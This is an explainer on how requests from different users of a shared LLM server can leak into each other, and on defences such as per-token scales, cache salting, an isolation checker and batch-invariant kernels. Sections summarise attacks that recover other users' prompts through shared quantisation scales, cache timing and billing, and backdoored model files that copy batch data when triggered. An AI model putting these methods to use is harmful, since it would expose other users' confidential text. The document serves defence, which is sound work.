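# Preventing input leakage between users of a shared AI model: deterministic kernels, isolation, cryptographic inference, and their costs

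## How one server runs many users' requests, and how they can affect each other

Input leakage between users of a shared AI model happens when one person's request affects the response another person receives from the same server, or when that response reveals the request. Companies that host large language models (LLMs) run many customers' requests at once on the same graphics processors (GPUs), so the requests are computed together, share memory and affect each other's waiting times. Most of these effects are small and harmless, such as a delay of a few milliseconds, but under some settings an outsider can use them to recover another person's text. Defences range from changing an option in the server's software to computing on encrypted text, and their overhead varies at least as widely.

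Here, a *user* is a party whose data must be kept separate from everyone else's. Many papers call this a "tenant". An *account* is the identity a provider uses to tell its customers apart. A company that builds a chatbot on a hosted model may serve thousands of end users through one account, and the provider cannot distinguish them unless the company indicates which user sent each request.

Providers share the hardware because a single request leaves it nearly idle. *LLMVisor* (2026), a system for working out how much running time each customer causes, cites a figure of 0.4% for the share of an Nvidia A100's processing units that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, uses when it answers one request at a time.

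### The path of a request

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through the code of vLLM, an open-source serving engine. Other engines work similarly. The server first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), records the arrival time, and puts the request in a waiting queue. If the provider runs several copies of the model, a router picks one, usually based on how busy each copy is.

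The engine then works in a loop of *steps*. In each step, a scheduler selects the requests to run, the GPU runs them through the model together in one forward pass, and the engine returns the new tokens and removes finished requests. The requests in one pass form a *batch*, and the other requests in a request's batch are its *companion requests*.

A request goes through two stages. During *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt and computes numbers called keys and values for every token, which it uses when processing all later tokens. The engine stores them in the *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer. During *decode*, the model produces the rest, one token per step. At each step it processes only the newest token and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache.

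Prefill involves a lot of arithmetic, while a decode step spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory to compute a single token. Ten decoding requests can share one fetch, so computing ten tokens can take about as long as computing one, as Gordic explains. Past a certain batch size, the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and each additional request lengthens the step.

During the forward pass, vLLM joins all the sequences in a batch end to end into one long sequence. Masks and position numbers keep each token from attending to another request's tokens. Keeping users in a batch separate therefore depends on correct arithmetic, because there is no memory boundary between them.

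Early serving systems kept a batch together until its last answer was complete. Modern ones use *continuous batching*, which adds new requests and removes finished ones between steps, so a request can share its batch with different requests for each token it produces. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reviews the code and documentation of ten engines and finds that all of them schedule in steps and by default admit waiting requests in order of arrival.

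A *token budget* limits how much fits into each step. The default in vLLM ranges from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, depending on the GPU's memory. It is 8,192 in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and 768 in DeepSpeed-FastGen. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, the scheduler first gives every decoding request its one token, then fills the rest of the budget with prefills, splitting a prompt into chunks if it does not fit. A larger budget gets new requests to their first token sooner but makes answers already in progress arrive less smoothly.

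If the budget is 2,048 tokens and 48 answers are in progress, those answers take 48 tokens and leave 2,000. A prompt of 5,000 tokens then needs three steps, with chunks of 2,000, 2,000 and 1,000. A 300-token prompt that arrives just behind it has to wait two full steps, although on its own it would have fitted into the first. Sun and Xiao timed a full step of this size at 156 milliseconds for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia L40S GPU, so the delay is about 0.3 seconds. The KV cache can also run out of room, in which case vLLM evicts some requests and recomputes their state later.

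The last piece is the *prefix cache*. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, so the engine can keep the keys and values of that text for the next request that starts the same way. vLLM stores the KV cache in blocks of 16 tokens and labels each full block with a hash, a short value computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. If two hashes match, everything up to that point matches too. When a request arrives, the engine reuses the longest run of matching blocks and starts the prefill after them. This is a *cache hit*. Blocks stay in the cache after their request ends, until the engine needs the space, and commercial providers describe retention times from about five minutes to 24 hours. A provider can limit matches to one account by mixing a secret value, called a salt, into the first block's hash.

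### Five routes from one request to another

Some operations compute one number from the whole batch and apply it to every request in it. Dynamic quantisation, which rounds values to eight bits to save time, can set its scale from the smallest and largest values in the batch. If one user's values lie between −1 and 1, the 255 available intervals are each about 0.008 wide. If another user's values in the same batch reach from −3 to 3, the intervals widen to about 0.024, and the first user's values are rounded three times more coarsely. In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used this dependence to recover 99.6 to 100% of another request's tokens in tests with two requests per batch, using only the probabilities that the server returned with their own output.

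Rounding also varies with the *shape* of the batch, meaning the number and length of the requests in it. Kernels, the GPU programs that run single operations, split up long sums differently depending on that shape. Because a computer rounds after every addition, a different split can change the last digits of the result. The content of the other requests generally doesn't affect this rounding. The effect on the answer can still be large, because one changed token alters everything after it. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) cites gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst task scores of hosted models on runs that should have been identical.

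Reused cached state is the third way one user's request can affect another's. A cache hit shows that someone recently sent the same text, and it also lets unrelated requests finish sooner. In Sun and Xiao's tests, a hit of 1,024 tokens let all 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 ms earlier.

Requests also slow each other down by sharing a machine. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured short requests at about 8 ms per output token. Running one request with a very long context alongside them raised this by 38.3%, and running two raised it by 79.7%. Requests also share resources other than the GPU. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) tested serving engines with automatically generated requests and found one that disrupted the CPU program driving the engine, which delayed every other user at once. These delays mostly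 reveal how busy the server is.

Finally, the server's code can have bugs. In 2023 a caching bug let some ChatGPT users see titles and histories of other people's chats, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, count 31 published vulnerabilities in vLLM alone. They also showed that, on a vLLM server they had tampered with, a user who introduced himself as Bob got a greeting meant for Alice. Such a fault can expose anything the server holds in readable form, which makes it potentially the worst of the five, but a patch can fix it without permanently slowing the server.

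### Non-interference

Computer security has called the missing property *non-interference* since the early 1980s. It means that nothing one user observes depends on what other users put in. Under non-interference, a user can't receive other users' data, and other users can't change that user's answers. Whether a system has this property depends on what counts as an observation.

The narrower version looks only at outputs. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, require that each user's output depend solely on that user's own input, and they set timing aside. Write O(x, C) for the output that a request x receives in the company of other requests C. The condition is

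O(x, C) = O(x, C′) for every x and any two sets of companions C and C′.

Language models usually pick their tokens at random, so the comparison has to fix the random seed or compare probabilities instead of single answers. Zhao and colleagues use a stricter condition that also requires the output to stay the same regardless of the request's position in the batch and the order in which requests arrive.

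The wider version covers everything a user can observe. Sun and Xiao include the content of each response, the arrival time of each token, the usage figures, the bill and any rejections, for the request in question and all later ones. They compare a case in which the victim has sent a certain text with one in which the victim has sent a fresh text of equal length. They call a server secure if the complete record of what another user observes has the same probability distribution in both cases. If the distributions differ, the *advantage* measures the difference. It is the probability that the best observer says "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the probability that the observer says so when it is not. An advantage of 0 means the observer learns nothing about whether the text is cached, and 1 means the observer can always tell.

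Keeping the length equal is a concession, because a busy server is slower than an idle one and no provider can hide that without reserving hardware for every customer. The definition protects the content of other people's requests but leaves the existence of traffic visible.

A server can satisfy output non-interference and still violate the wider property. For example, a law firm might send a confidential draft contract of 4,096 tokens to a server that computes every answer identically whatever the batch, but shares one prefix cache among all its customers. A few minutes later, a rival who has obtained the same draft sends it with a question of its own. The rival receives word for word the answer it would have received if the law firm had never sent the contract, so output non-interference holds. But the first token arrives about 0.3 seconds earlier on the L40S GPU that Sun and Xiao used,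 so the rival can conclude that somebody else is working with this contract, which violates the wider property.

The bill may also reveal a cache hit, without any need to time responses. OpenAI states in its guide to prompt caching that a hit does not change how the model generates its output. However, the response reports the number of cached tokens, which cost a tenth or a twentieth of the normal input price. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prices as low as a fortieth of the normal rate. OpenAI does not share caches across organisations, so the problem does not arise between the law firm and its rival if each has its own account. It returns if both use a legal-research service that has a single account, and OpenAI's guide recommends that such a service give each customer a separate cache key.

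### Three adversaries

A defence only makes sense against somebody in particular, and three different parties come into question here.

The first kind of attacker is another customer. Sun and Xiao assume one who has a few ordinary accounts within the normal rate limits, knows the text to test for, and has no control over other people's traffic. This attacker can use only what the server returns. Most defences in this field are meant to stop such a customer: operations that compute each user's numbers separately, deterministic kernels, separate caches and control over response times. But if the customer finds a bug that allows running code on the server, only a barrier outside the serving software helps. That could be a separate server for each user, or the small monitoring program of Shi and colleagues, which holds the decryption keys and tracks which user owns each piece of GPU memory.

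The second is whoever supplied the model file. Many companies download models from public hubs, and a model file describes a sequence of operations as well as weights. Küchler and colleagues showed that somebody who can edit these operations can add ones that copy data from one place in the batch to another, and can keep them inactive until a particular prompt triggers them. Deterministic kernels offer no protection, because they would run the added operations exactly as written. A separate cache does not help either, since the copying takes place within the batch. The defence is to inspect the model's operations before loading it, which Küchler and colleagues do with an automatic checker. Among 1,680 model files from the hub Hugging Face, it found 269 that leak between users, all unintentionally, because of the batch-wide quantisation described above.

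The last adversary is the provider itself, an administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the operating system. This adversary can read the machine's memory directly, so isolating customers from one another does not help. Three kinds of defence apply. In confidential computing, the hardware encrypts memory and proves which software is running. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted inputs. Secure multi-party computation splits each input among several parties so that none of them sees it.

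A defence against the provider does not necessarily protect against the other two. Confidential hardware keeps an administrator out, but the requests inside it may still share a batch, a cache and a clock. Küchler and colleagues point out that a doctored model could get around the guarantees of confidential hardware or multi-party computation if it processes several people's inputs together. Shi and colleagues leave timing and other *side channels* (ways information escapes other than through the intended output) out of scope for both versions of their system.

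### Measuring the cost

Papers in this field report costs in several units:

- *Time to first token* is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. It consists mainly of queueing and prefill.
- *Inter-token latency* is the gap between two successive tokens, and *time per output token* is the average of these gaps over one answer.
- *End-to-end latency* is the time to first token plus all the gaps after it.
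- *Throughput* is the number of tokens or requests that a server completes per second. *Goodput* counts only the requests that also met a target for latency.
- *Accuracy* matters wherever a defence changes the arithmetic, for instance by replacing a function in the model with an approximation.

Slowdowns appear sometimes as extra time and sometimes as lost throughput, and readers easily take one for the other. If a defence makes the same work take a fraction s longer, the server completes 1/(1+s) as much per second as before. The lost share of throughput is therefore

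L = 1 − 1/(1+s).

With 50% more time, s is 0.5 and L is 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. The reverse is s = L/(1 − L).

| Extra time | Lost throughput |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 300% | 75% |

The percentage increase in time and the percentage loss of throughput are close for small slowdowns but far apart for large ones. Zhao and colleagues report that kernels which give the same result in every batch lengthened one decode step from 19.4 to 88.4 ms, and that such kernels lowered throughput by up to 74%. The longer step takes 356% more time, which the formula converts to a 78% loss of throughput, close to the reported 74%. The two losses differ because the first comes from a single step with 32 requests and the second from whole workloads, including prefill. The paper also reports that its own system achieved up to 324% more throughput than those kernels. That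 is 4.24 times as much, so the kernels' throughput was up to 76% lower than the system's.

The formula assumes a server with more work than it can handle. If the server has spare capacity, a slower step delays answers but doesn't change the number of requests completed per hour. Conversely, Shi and colleagues measured hardly any added latency from their ownership tracking, but it reduced throughput by up to 5% when they saturated the server.

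## Model operations that mix data from several users

Even without a server bug, one user's input has changed another user's answer when a language model rounded numbers using a scale shared between users, or sent tokens to parts of the model that accept only a limited number of them. Both operations have replacements that prevent this, and replacing the shared scale has practically no downside.

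### One scale for the whole batch

A model's weights stay the same after training, but its *activations*, the intermediate numbers inside the network, change with every request. Most models compute with 16-bit numbers. *Quantisation* converts them to eight bits or fewer, which saves memory and speeds up multiplication. An engineer can quantise the weights before the server starts, so users cannot influence the result. Activations are harder to quantise because the right *scale*, the distance between neighbouring values that the shorter format can represent, depends on how large the activations turn out to be.

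Static quantisation fixes the scale in advance from a set of sample texts, so other users in the batch can't affect it. Foerster and colleagues note that TensorRT-LLM's default eight-bit modes work this way. Dynamic quantisation recalculates the scale in each forward pass, which is usually more accurate because the scale fits the current text.

Dynamic quantisation leaks when it uses one scale for a whole *tensor*, an array of numbers that here holds the activations of every request in the batch. For eight-bit integers, which have 256 possible values, the formula is

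scale = (max − min) / 255,

where max and min are the largest and smallest activations in the tensor. The server divides each activation by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and adds an offset so that the result lies between 0 and 255. Undoing these steps gives back the original activation, apart from the rounding error.

Suppose a user's activations run from −1 to 1 and one of them is 0.30. If the request runs alone, the scale is 2/255, or about 0.0078. The activation is 38.25 steps from zero, which rounds to 38 steps, or 0.298. If a companion request has activations of up to 4, the combined range is −1 to 4 and the scale becomes 5/255, or about 0.0196. The activation is then 15.3 steps from zero, which rounds to 15 steps, so the model continues with 0.294 instead of 0.298, even though the user's prompt is the same.

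| Largest companion activation | Scale | 0.30 becomes | 0.10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| no companion | 0.0078 | 0.298 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.0157 | 0.298 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.0196 | 0.294 | 0.098 |

A single activation may not show the difference. If a companion's activations reach 3, 0.30 rounds to the same value as it would without the companion, but 0.10 does not. A real model has hundreds or thousands of activations per token and many layers, each quantised layer with its own scale, so rounding is unlikely to hide every change. A companion does not affect a layer's scale if its activations there stay within the user's own range, because the maximum and minimum are then the same as without it.

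### What the shared scale revealed in tests

In an April 2026 study, Foerster and colleagues tested how much of another user's text an attacker could recover through this dependence. They ran three small language models, with 1, 70 and 135 million parameters, on CPUs. Each batch contained one request from the attacker and one from the victim, whose secret text was up to 20 tokens long. The attacker knew which model was running and that it used dynamic quantisation. At each step, the attacker also saw the log probability of the most likely next token in their own answer.

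The attacker recovers the text one token at a time by testing guesses, so predictable text is much easier to recover than unusual text. The model with one million parameters was trained on simple children's stories. Recovering such a story took 424 guesses per token on average, compared with about 8,100 for sentences from Wikipedia and about 25,000 for guessing at random.

The recovery rates of 99.6 to 100% count only the runs that finished within four hours. All 100 runs on children's stories finished, but with the same model only 12 of 100 finished on Wikipedia text and 8 of 100 on news. The two larger models were trained on general web text, and 96 and 88 of their runs on Wikipedia text finished in time. The rates therefore show that the signal is clean when the attacker has enough time, but not that an attacker can read any text at will.

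A second experiment used images of handwritten digits. If the victim's image was on the attacker's list of 10,000 candidates, the attacker identified it in every trial on the two deeper networks. When the researchers removed the image from the list and asked only which digit it showed, the attacker was right in 10 to 16% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. The leak therefore reliably confirms a listed candidate but reveals almost nothing about an unlisted input. This limit protects text less than images, because an attacker can list every token in a public vocabulary of about 50,000 entries.

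Foerster and colleagues did not attack a live service, which would be harder than their tests partly because of noise. They sent the same short prompt 20 times to a hosted Llama model with random sampling switched off, and the log probabilities still varied. The attack depends on matching such numbers to within a millionth. The noise comes from differences in hardware and software, and a provider that removes it to get reproducible answers would also remove this obstacle to the attack.

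The other obstacle is the size of real batches. Foerster and colleagues argue, correctly in principle, that an attacker could fill the remaining places with identical requests, and that larger batches add noise without removing the dependence. In practice, other customers compete for those places. If a step contains 48 answers in progress and 2,000 tokens of a new prompt, the maximum and minimum are taken over 2,048 tokens, and any one token will rarely set either. The published rates come from conditions that favour the attacker and probably overstate the danger on a busy server.

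### One scale per token

Calculating a separate scale for each token fixes this. A token belongs to exactly one request, so the maximum and minimum come from that user's numbers alone. In the example above, 0.30 is stored as 0.298 whatever the companion contains. The operator doesn't need to detect an attacker or add noise, and sending more requests doesn't help the attacker, because other users' values no longer enter the calculation.

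Foerster and colleagues conclude that computing a separate scale for each token can be faster on modern GPUs than computing one shared scale. In a decode step with 48 requests and 4,096 activations per token, a shared scale requires finding the largest and smallest of 196,608 numbers. A GPU splits this search among blocks of processing units that work independently, and the blocks then have to exchange results and wait for each other. With one scale per token, the GPU runs 48 separate searches over 4,096 numbers each, and the blocks do not need to communicate.

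The matrix multiplication that follows can still be slowed by applying the scales in a separate step, because the program must write the large result to memory and read it back. A combined kernel multiplies the matrices and applies the scales in one operation. vLLM's *PTPC-FP8* (2025), written by AMD and Embedded LLM, reports that the combined kernel ran up to 2.5 times as fast as the two-step version. With it, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 1.01 times its throughput with one scale per tensor. These tests used FP8, an eight-bit floating-point format that spaces its values unevenly but needs a scale just as integers do.

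Separate scales also tend to improve accuracy, because large language models produce a few activations that are far bigger than the rest. With a shared scale, these outliers leave few of the available bits for everything else in the batch. With separate scales, an outlier affects only its own token. In the AMD tests, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answered 250 grade-school maths problems:

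| Format | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No quantisation (16 bits) | 73.2% |
| FP8, one activation scale per token | 70.8% |
| FP8, one activation scale per tensor | 69.2% |

The two FP8 versions differ by only four questions, which could easily be chance. The version with per-token activation scales also used finer scales for the weights, so the activation scales may account for only part of the gain. The two versions performed almost identically on a test of predicting Wikipedia text. These results are still good enough here, since a defence only has to avoid making the model worse.

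### Which settings are exposed

The danger depends on one setting, so it matters what popular software does when an operator switches quantisation on. Foerster and colleagues list four exposed configurations:

| Software | Exposed setting | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | FP8 quantisation while the model loads | default for this mode |
| SGLang, another serving engine | FP8 through the torchao library, per-tensor version | optional |
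| ONNX Runtime | dynamic quantisation to eight-bit integers | default |
| PyTorch | dynamic quantisation with the per-tensor setting | default |

These defaults apply only when someone has chosen the relevant mode. A vLLM server that runs a model in 16 bits computes no activation scales. Methods that quantise only the weights, such as the popular four-bit formats AWQ and GPTQ, don't compute them either. The eight-bit integer modes of vLLM, SGLang and DeepSpeed already used one scale per token. The general-purpose tools in ONNX Runtime and PyTorch were designed before serving engines for language models adopted separate scales.

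The entry for vLLM is too broad. As of November 2026, vLLM's *Online Quantization* still lists a per-tensor activation scale for the scheme `fp8_per_tensor`. It adds that on Nvidia's Ada and Hopper GPUs, linear layers (the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model) use per-token scales "for better performance". In the source code, vLLM uses per-token scales in linear layers wherever it can run the FP8 kernels of CUTLASS, an Nvidia library, and otherwise uses one scale per tensor. An older release did the same, so the study's label was probably already wrong for such GPUs when the study appeared. The developers closed this leak to improve speed, and the documentation doesn't mention privacy.

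vLLM may still use the shared scale in linear layers on GPUs that can't run the CUTLASS kernels, including AMD GPUs. It also requests a per-tensor scale for the expert layers of mixture-of-experts models (explained below), although a separate routine then picks the kernel that runs them. An operator can avoid both problems by choosing another scheme, such as `fp8_per_block`, which computes a scale for each group of 128 neighbouring activations within one token. The operator can select this scheme for expert layers alone.

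New number formats can bring the shared scale back. PyTorch lists a prototype for the four-bit format NVFP4 that scales activations twice while the model runs, once per small block and once per tensor. If the tensor contains several users' activations, the per-tensor scale creates the same dependence between users. vLLM lists a scheme called `nvfp4_per_token`, so the format evidently doesn't require a shared scale. For any format, an operator can check whether the numbers used to compute each scale can come from more than one request.

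### Experts with limited capacity

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces some of its layers with many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert, and the scores determine which few experts process the token. The model can therefore have a very large number of weights without using all of them for each token.

Some experts get more tokens than others, but hardware works best when the load is divided evenly. Some models therefore gave each expert a fixed capacity per batch, and tokens that didn't fit went to a different expert or skipped the layer. In a related design, *expert-choice routing*, each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens in the batch until it is full.

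The requests in a batch compete for places in an expert. Suppose an expert accepts the three tokens with the highest scores. A user's token scores 0.6, and tokens from other requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, so the user's token ranks third and is accepted. If the token that scored 0.4 had scored 0.8 instead, the user's token would have ranked fourth and missed that expert, and the answer might have been different.

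Foerster and colleagues summarise two papers from 2024 that showed this competition could do harm. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona found that an attacker could degrade or manipulate the answers of other users in the batch by filling up an expert's places. Yona, Shumailov, Hayes and Carlini then recovered other users' prompts from models with expert-choice routing by exploiting how the software treats tokens with equal scores. Küchler and colleagues describe this type of leak as inefficient, and it can affect only mixture-of-experts models with a capacity limit.

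The defence is to remove the capacity limit and let each token use its highest-scoring experts. The router calculates a token's scores from that token's activations and the model's weights, so the rest of the batch doesn't affect the choice. vLLM's FP8 code for expert layers works with choices made this way. It passes the kernel each token's selected experts and their weights, and the call has no capacity setting.

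Without a limit on how many tokens each expert processes, the work is less evenly divided among GPUs. If eight experts sit on eight GPUs and 2,048 tokens use two experts each, there are 4,096 visits, or 512 per expert on average. A limit of 25% above the average would allow 640 visits per expert. If 900 tokens are routed to the same expert, a model with the limit skips the expert for 260 of them. A model without it processes all 900 while the other GPUs wait, and the busiest GPU has about 41% more work than the limit would have allowed. The delay shrinks if the traffic spreads evenly or if the provider puts copies of busy experts on several GPUs. A single GPU doesn't have this delay, and the only extra work is processing the visits that the limit would have skipped.

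Other users' tokens can still affect a request in two weaker ways. The time a step takes depends on which experts process those tokens, so some of their influence moves from the answers to the timing. The number of tokens that reach an expert also changes the size of the matrices it multiplies, which can alter the rounding. Batch-invariant kernels address this second effect.

### Checking a model before it runs

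Küchler and colleagues built the Batch Isolation Checker to inspect model files for operations that combine data across requests. It is meant to catch files that have been tampered with, in which a few added operations are enough to copy another user's answer into the attacker's own. Once triggered, the copying always succeeds, because these operations only move data from one place in the batch to another.

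The checker reads files in ONNX, an open format that describes a model as a graph of operations. It follows ownership through the graph in three steps:

1. It gives each user in the batch a number and attaches this label to every element of that user's input. The model's weights get a neutral label. It also notes which label each element of the output ought to have.
2. It goes through the graph one operation at a time and works out the label of each result from the labels of everything that went into it.
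3. It compares the labels on the output with the expected ones. If every element carries only its owner's label, the model is safe to run with several users in a batch. If any element carries another user's label as well, the checker flags the model.

Recording the complete set of users behind every number would take a lot of memory, because a tensor can have millions of elements and a batch can have many users. The checker stores only the smallest and the largest user number that contributed. Combining two labels follows a simple rule:

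(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d)).

The neutral label is (+∞, −∞), which changes nothing when combined with another label. An element from user 1 starts with the label (1, 1), and one from user 2 with (2, 2). Multiplying user 1's element by a weight, which has the neutral label, gives a result labeled (min(1, +∞), max(1, −∞)), which is still (1, 1). Adding user 1's element to user 2's gives a result labeled (1, 2). The two numbers differ, which means more than one user contributed.

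Later operations can't hide the mixing. If the model adds an element labeled (1, 2) to another of user 1's elements, the result is also labeled (1, 2), because the minimum can only fall and the maximum can only rise. In a larger batch, the label (1, 3) doesn't show whether user 2's data was also involved, but it indicates mixing either way.

The rule flags the shared scale. The model computes max and min over the whole tensor, so with two users the scale gets the label (1, 2). It then divides every activation by this scale, so every result also gets the label (1, 2), including results that belong entirely to user 1. With one scale per token, each scale has only one user's label, and the labels stay separate.

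Most operations need only a simple rule. An operation that changes each element independently keeps the labels as they are, and one that rearranges elements rearranges the labels in the same way. Each result of a matrix multiplication gets the combined labels of all the elements used to compute it. The checker also marks values that come from a random generator. If a random value later decides where the model reads or writes data, the checker has to assume that the read or write could reach any part of the batch.

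The 1,680 Hugging Face files that Küchler and colleagues checked came from 519 repositories and totaled about a terabyte. The checker found that 269 files leak and proved that 361 do not leak between users. All the leaks came from one ONNX operation, DynamicQuantizeLinear, which uses a single scale for the entire tensor. The other 1,050 files received no verdict. To get one, a file had to pass a format check, use batching, have tensor sizes that could be fixed in advance, and contain only operations for which the checker has a rule. Among the files with a verdict, 43% leaked, but the researchers had deliberately picked eight-bit and 16-bit versions, so this share is weak evidence about hosted services.

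Even the most complex file took less than 30 minutes to check on a machine with 32 virtual processors. Each file is checked only once, and the check doesn't slow down the server afterwards. Tracking ownership while the server runs is a different defence, and it adds ongoing overhead.

The proof applies to only one fixed set of input sizes. A tampered model could copy data only at other sizes, so Küchler and colleagues advise checking every variant that goes into production. This is awkward with continuous batching, where the number of requests and tokens can change at every step. An operator would have to restrict the server to a few fixed sizes and pad each batch to fit one of them. The checker also can't handle models that run as ordinary programs instead of fixed graphs, such as models in vLLM, whose graphs exist only as Python code.

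Küchler and colleagues assume that the compiler translates the graph faithfully and that the code that batches requests and manages the KV cache is correct. They do not address leaks through timing. Their labels track data but not rounding, so a model that passes the check can still give a user slightly different numbers when the batch size changes.

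## Batch-invariant kernels

Even when a model keeps every user's data separate, its answer to a prompt can change with the number and length of the other requests on the server. This happens even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. Batch-invariant kernels prevent it by adding up each user's numbers in the same order regardless of the other requests in the batch. They make answers reproducible and leaks between users easier to find, but they reportedly reduce a server's throughput by anywhere from almost nothing to three quarters.

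### Why the answer depends on load

Suppose a computer rounds to three significant digits after every addition and has to compute 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4. Adding from left to right, it first gets 100.4, which rounds to 100. The next two additions also round to 100, so the result is 100. If it instead adds the first two numbers and the last two separately, it gets 100 and 0.8. Their sum, 100.8, rounds to 101. The exact answer is 101.2.

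Batch size can determine whether a GPU splits a sum. A GPU has many *cores*, groups of processing units that work independently. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two cores. If the batch contains one row, the kernel gives each core half of it, so neither is idle. If the batch contains four rows, each core adds up two whole rows from left to right. A user whose row is 100, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 therefore gets 101 if it is the only row in the batch and 100 if there are three others, whatever numbers the others contain.

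Real kernels usually add with 32-bit numbers, so the differences are much smaller. They matter when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, because a tiny change can then reverse their order. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature 0. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

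The variation can affect function calls and safety filters as well as wording. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) tested 188 function-calling queries and found that changing the batch changed the call in two of them. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Security Modules* that the variation can also flip the decision of a safety filter that reads the model's activations, if the request lies very close to the filter's threshold.

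Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model's forward pass normally has no step in which cores add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Many engineers used to blame such steps for answers that vary. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits each time. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would therefore repeat its answers exactly, but a user can't control what other people send.

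Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, found the same pattern in six image generators. With the prompt and random seed fixed, repeating a run reproduced every image to the last bit, but generating an image in a batch instead of alone changed nearly all of them. The size of the effect depends on the model, as HiDream-O1 was unaffected in two of the three number formats they tried.

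Repeated runs can differ even when no other requests share the batch. Qi and colleagues sent the same prompt by itself several times on an Nvidia H100 and got different answers. At the 280th token, one candidate's score was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another, which reversed the ranking of two tokens. These are adjacent values in the 16-bit format the model used, so a single rounding step was enough to cause the change. The variation came from an attention kernel in Nvidia's cuDNN library and stopped when the researchers disabled that kernel. An operator who wants reproducible answers has to rule out such kernels before dealing with batch effects.

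### Fixing the order, operation by operation

A kernel F is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result in any batch and at any position:

F(X)ᵢ = F(X′)ⱼ whenever xᵢ = x′ⱼ.

Here X and X′ are two batches, which may differ in size, and xᵢ and x′ⱼ are the same request at position i in X and position j in X′. Most operations in a language model process each number separately and already meet this condition. Thinking Machines Lab changed the three that add numbers together: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

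**RMSNorm** rescales a token's activations by their root mean square, which requires adding up their squares. The batch-invariant kernel always gives a token's whole row to one core, so the order of addition within a row stays the same even when a large batch gives each core several rows. When a small batch has fewer rows than cores, an ordinary kernel would split the rows, whereas the batch-invariant one leaves some cores idle. This wastes little time because a small batch finishes quickly.

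**Matrix multiplication** produces a table of numbers, each of which is a long sum of products. Kernels divide this table into tiles and give each tile to one core, which computes its sums in full. If the table has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns and a tile covers 128 by 128, there are only 64 tiles, too few to use all the cores of a modern GPU. In such cases, standard libraries split each sum between cores, a technique called *Split-K*, which changes the order of addition as in the example above.

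The GPU's matrix instructions cause a second difference. Each instruction processes a tile of fixed size and adds numbers in its own order, and libraries pick instructions with smaller tiles for smaller batches. Thinking Machines Lab therefore compiles one configuration, with one tile size and one instruction, and uses it for every shape. If the instruction handles 256 rows and the batch has 32, seven eighths of the computation is wasted. The company measured a performance loss of about 20% compared with cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library, and considerably more at very small batch sizes.

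**Attention** is the hardest of the three because it adds up contributions from all earlier tokens of the request. The order of addition depends on the other requests and on how the engine splits this one. For example, if a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and a request has 80 tokens in the KV cache and 48 new ones, handling the two groups separately takes five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Processing all 128 tokens at once would take four blocks, and the sums would have different boundaries. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel starts solves this, because the kernel then always processes one continuous sequence.

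The splitting problem recurs with long contexts. During decode, each request adds only one new token, which must be compared with thousands of cached ones, so kernels divide the cached tokens among several cores. They usually choose the number of parts based on how many cores are free. A cache of 1,000 tokens might be split into four parts of 250 on a busy GPU or eight parts of 125 on a quieter one. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts and lets their number vary. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens are always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

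With these kernels, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical.

The engine must also cut long prompts only at the boundaries between attention chunks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens, a limit of 8,192 tokens per step and attention computed in chunks of 2,048 tokens. The first prompt leaves room for 2,192 tokens. An ordinary scheduler fills that room with the start of the second prompt and cuts it 144 tokens into its second chunk, so the position of the cut depends on the length of somebody else's prompt. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of 2,048, so it processes one whole chunk of the second prompt and leaves the rest for a later step.

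LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, ran 50 trials per test with three different attention kernels. The ordinary mode produced as many as 18 different answers to the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. SGLang also supports random sampling. It derives the randomness from each request's seed, so the same prompt and seed always produce the same answer.

### Models that run on several GPUs

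Large models need several GPUs, and engines usually divide each layer's weights among them, which is called *tensor parallelism*. In some layers, each GPU computes some of the outputs in full. In others, each GPU computes a partial sum and the GPUs then add these together, so the order of addition depends on the number of GPUs. In the three-digit example, one GPU that adds from left to right gets 100, while two GPUs that each add half of the numbers get 101. Batch-invariant kernels on each GPU don't prevent this, because the difference arises when the GPUs combine their results.

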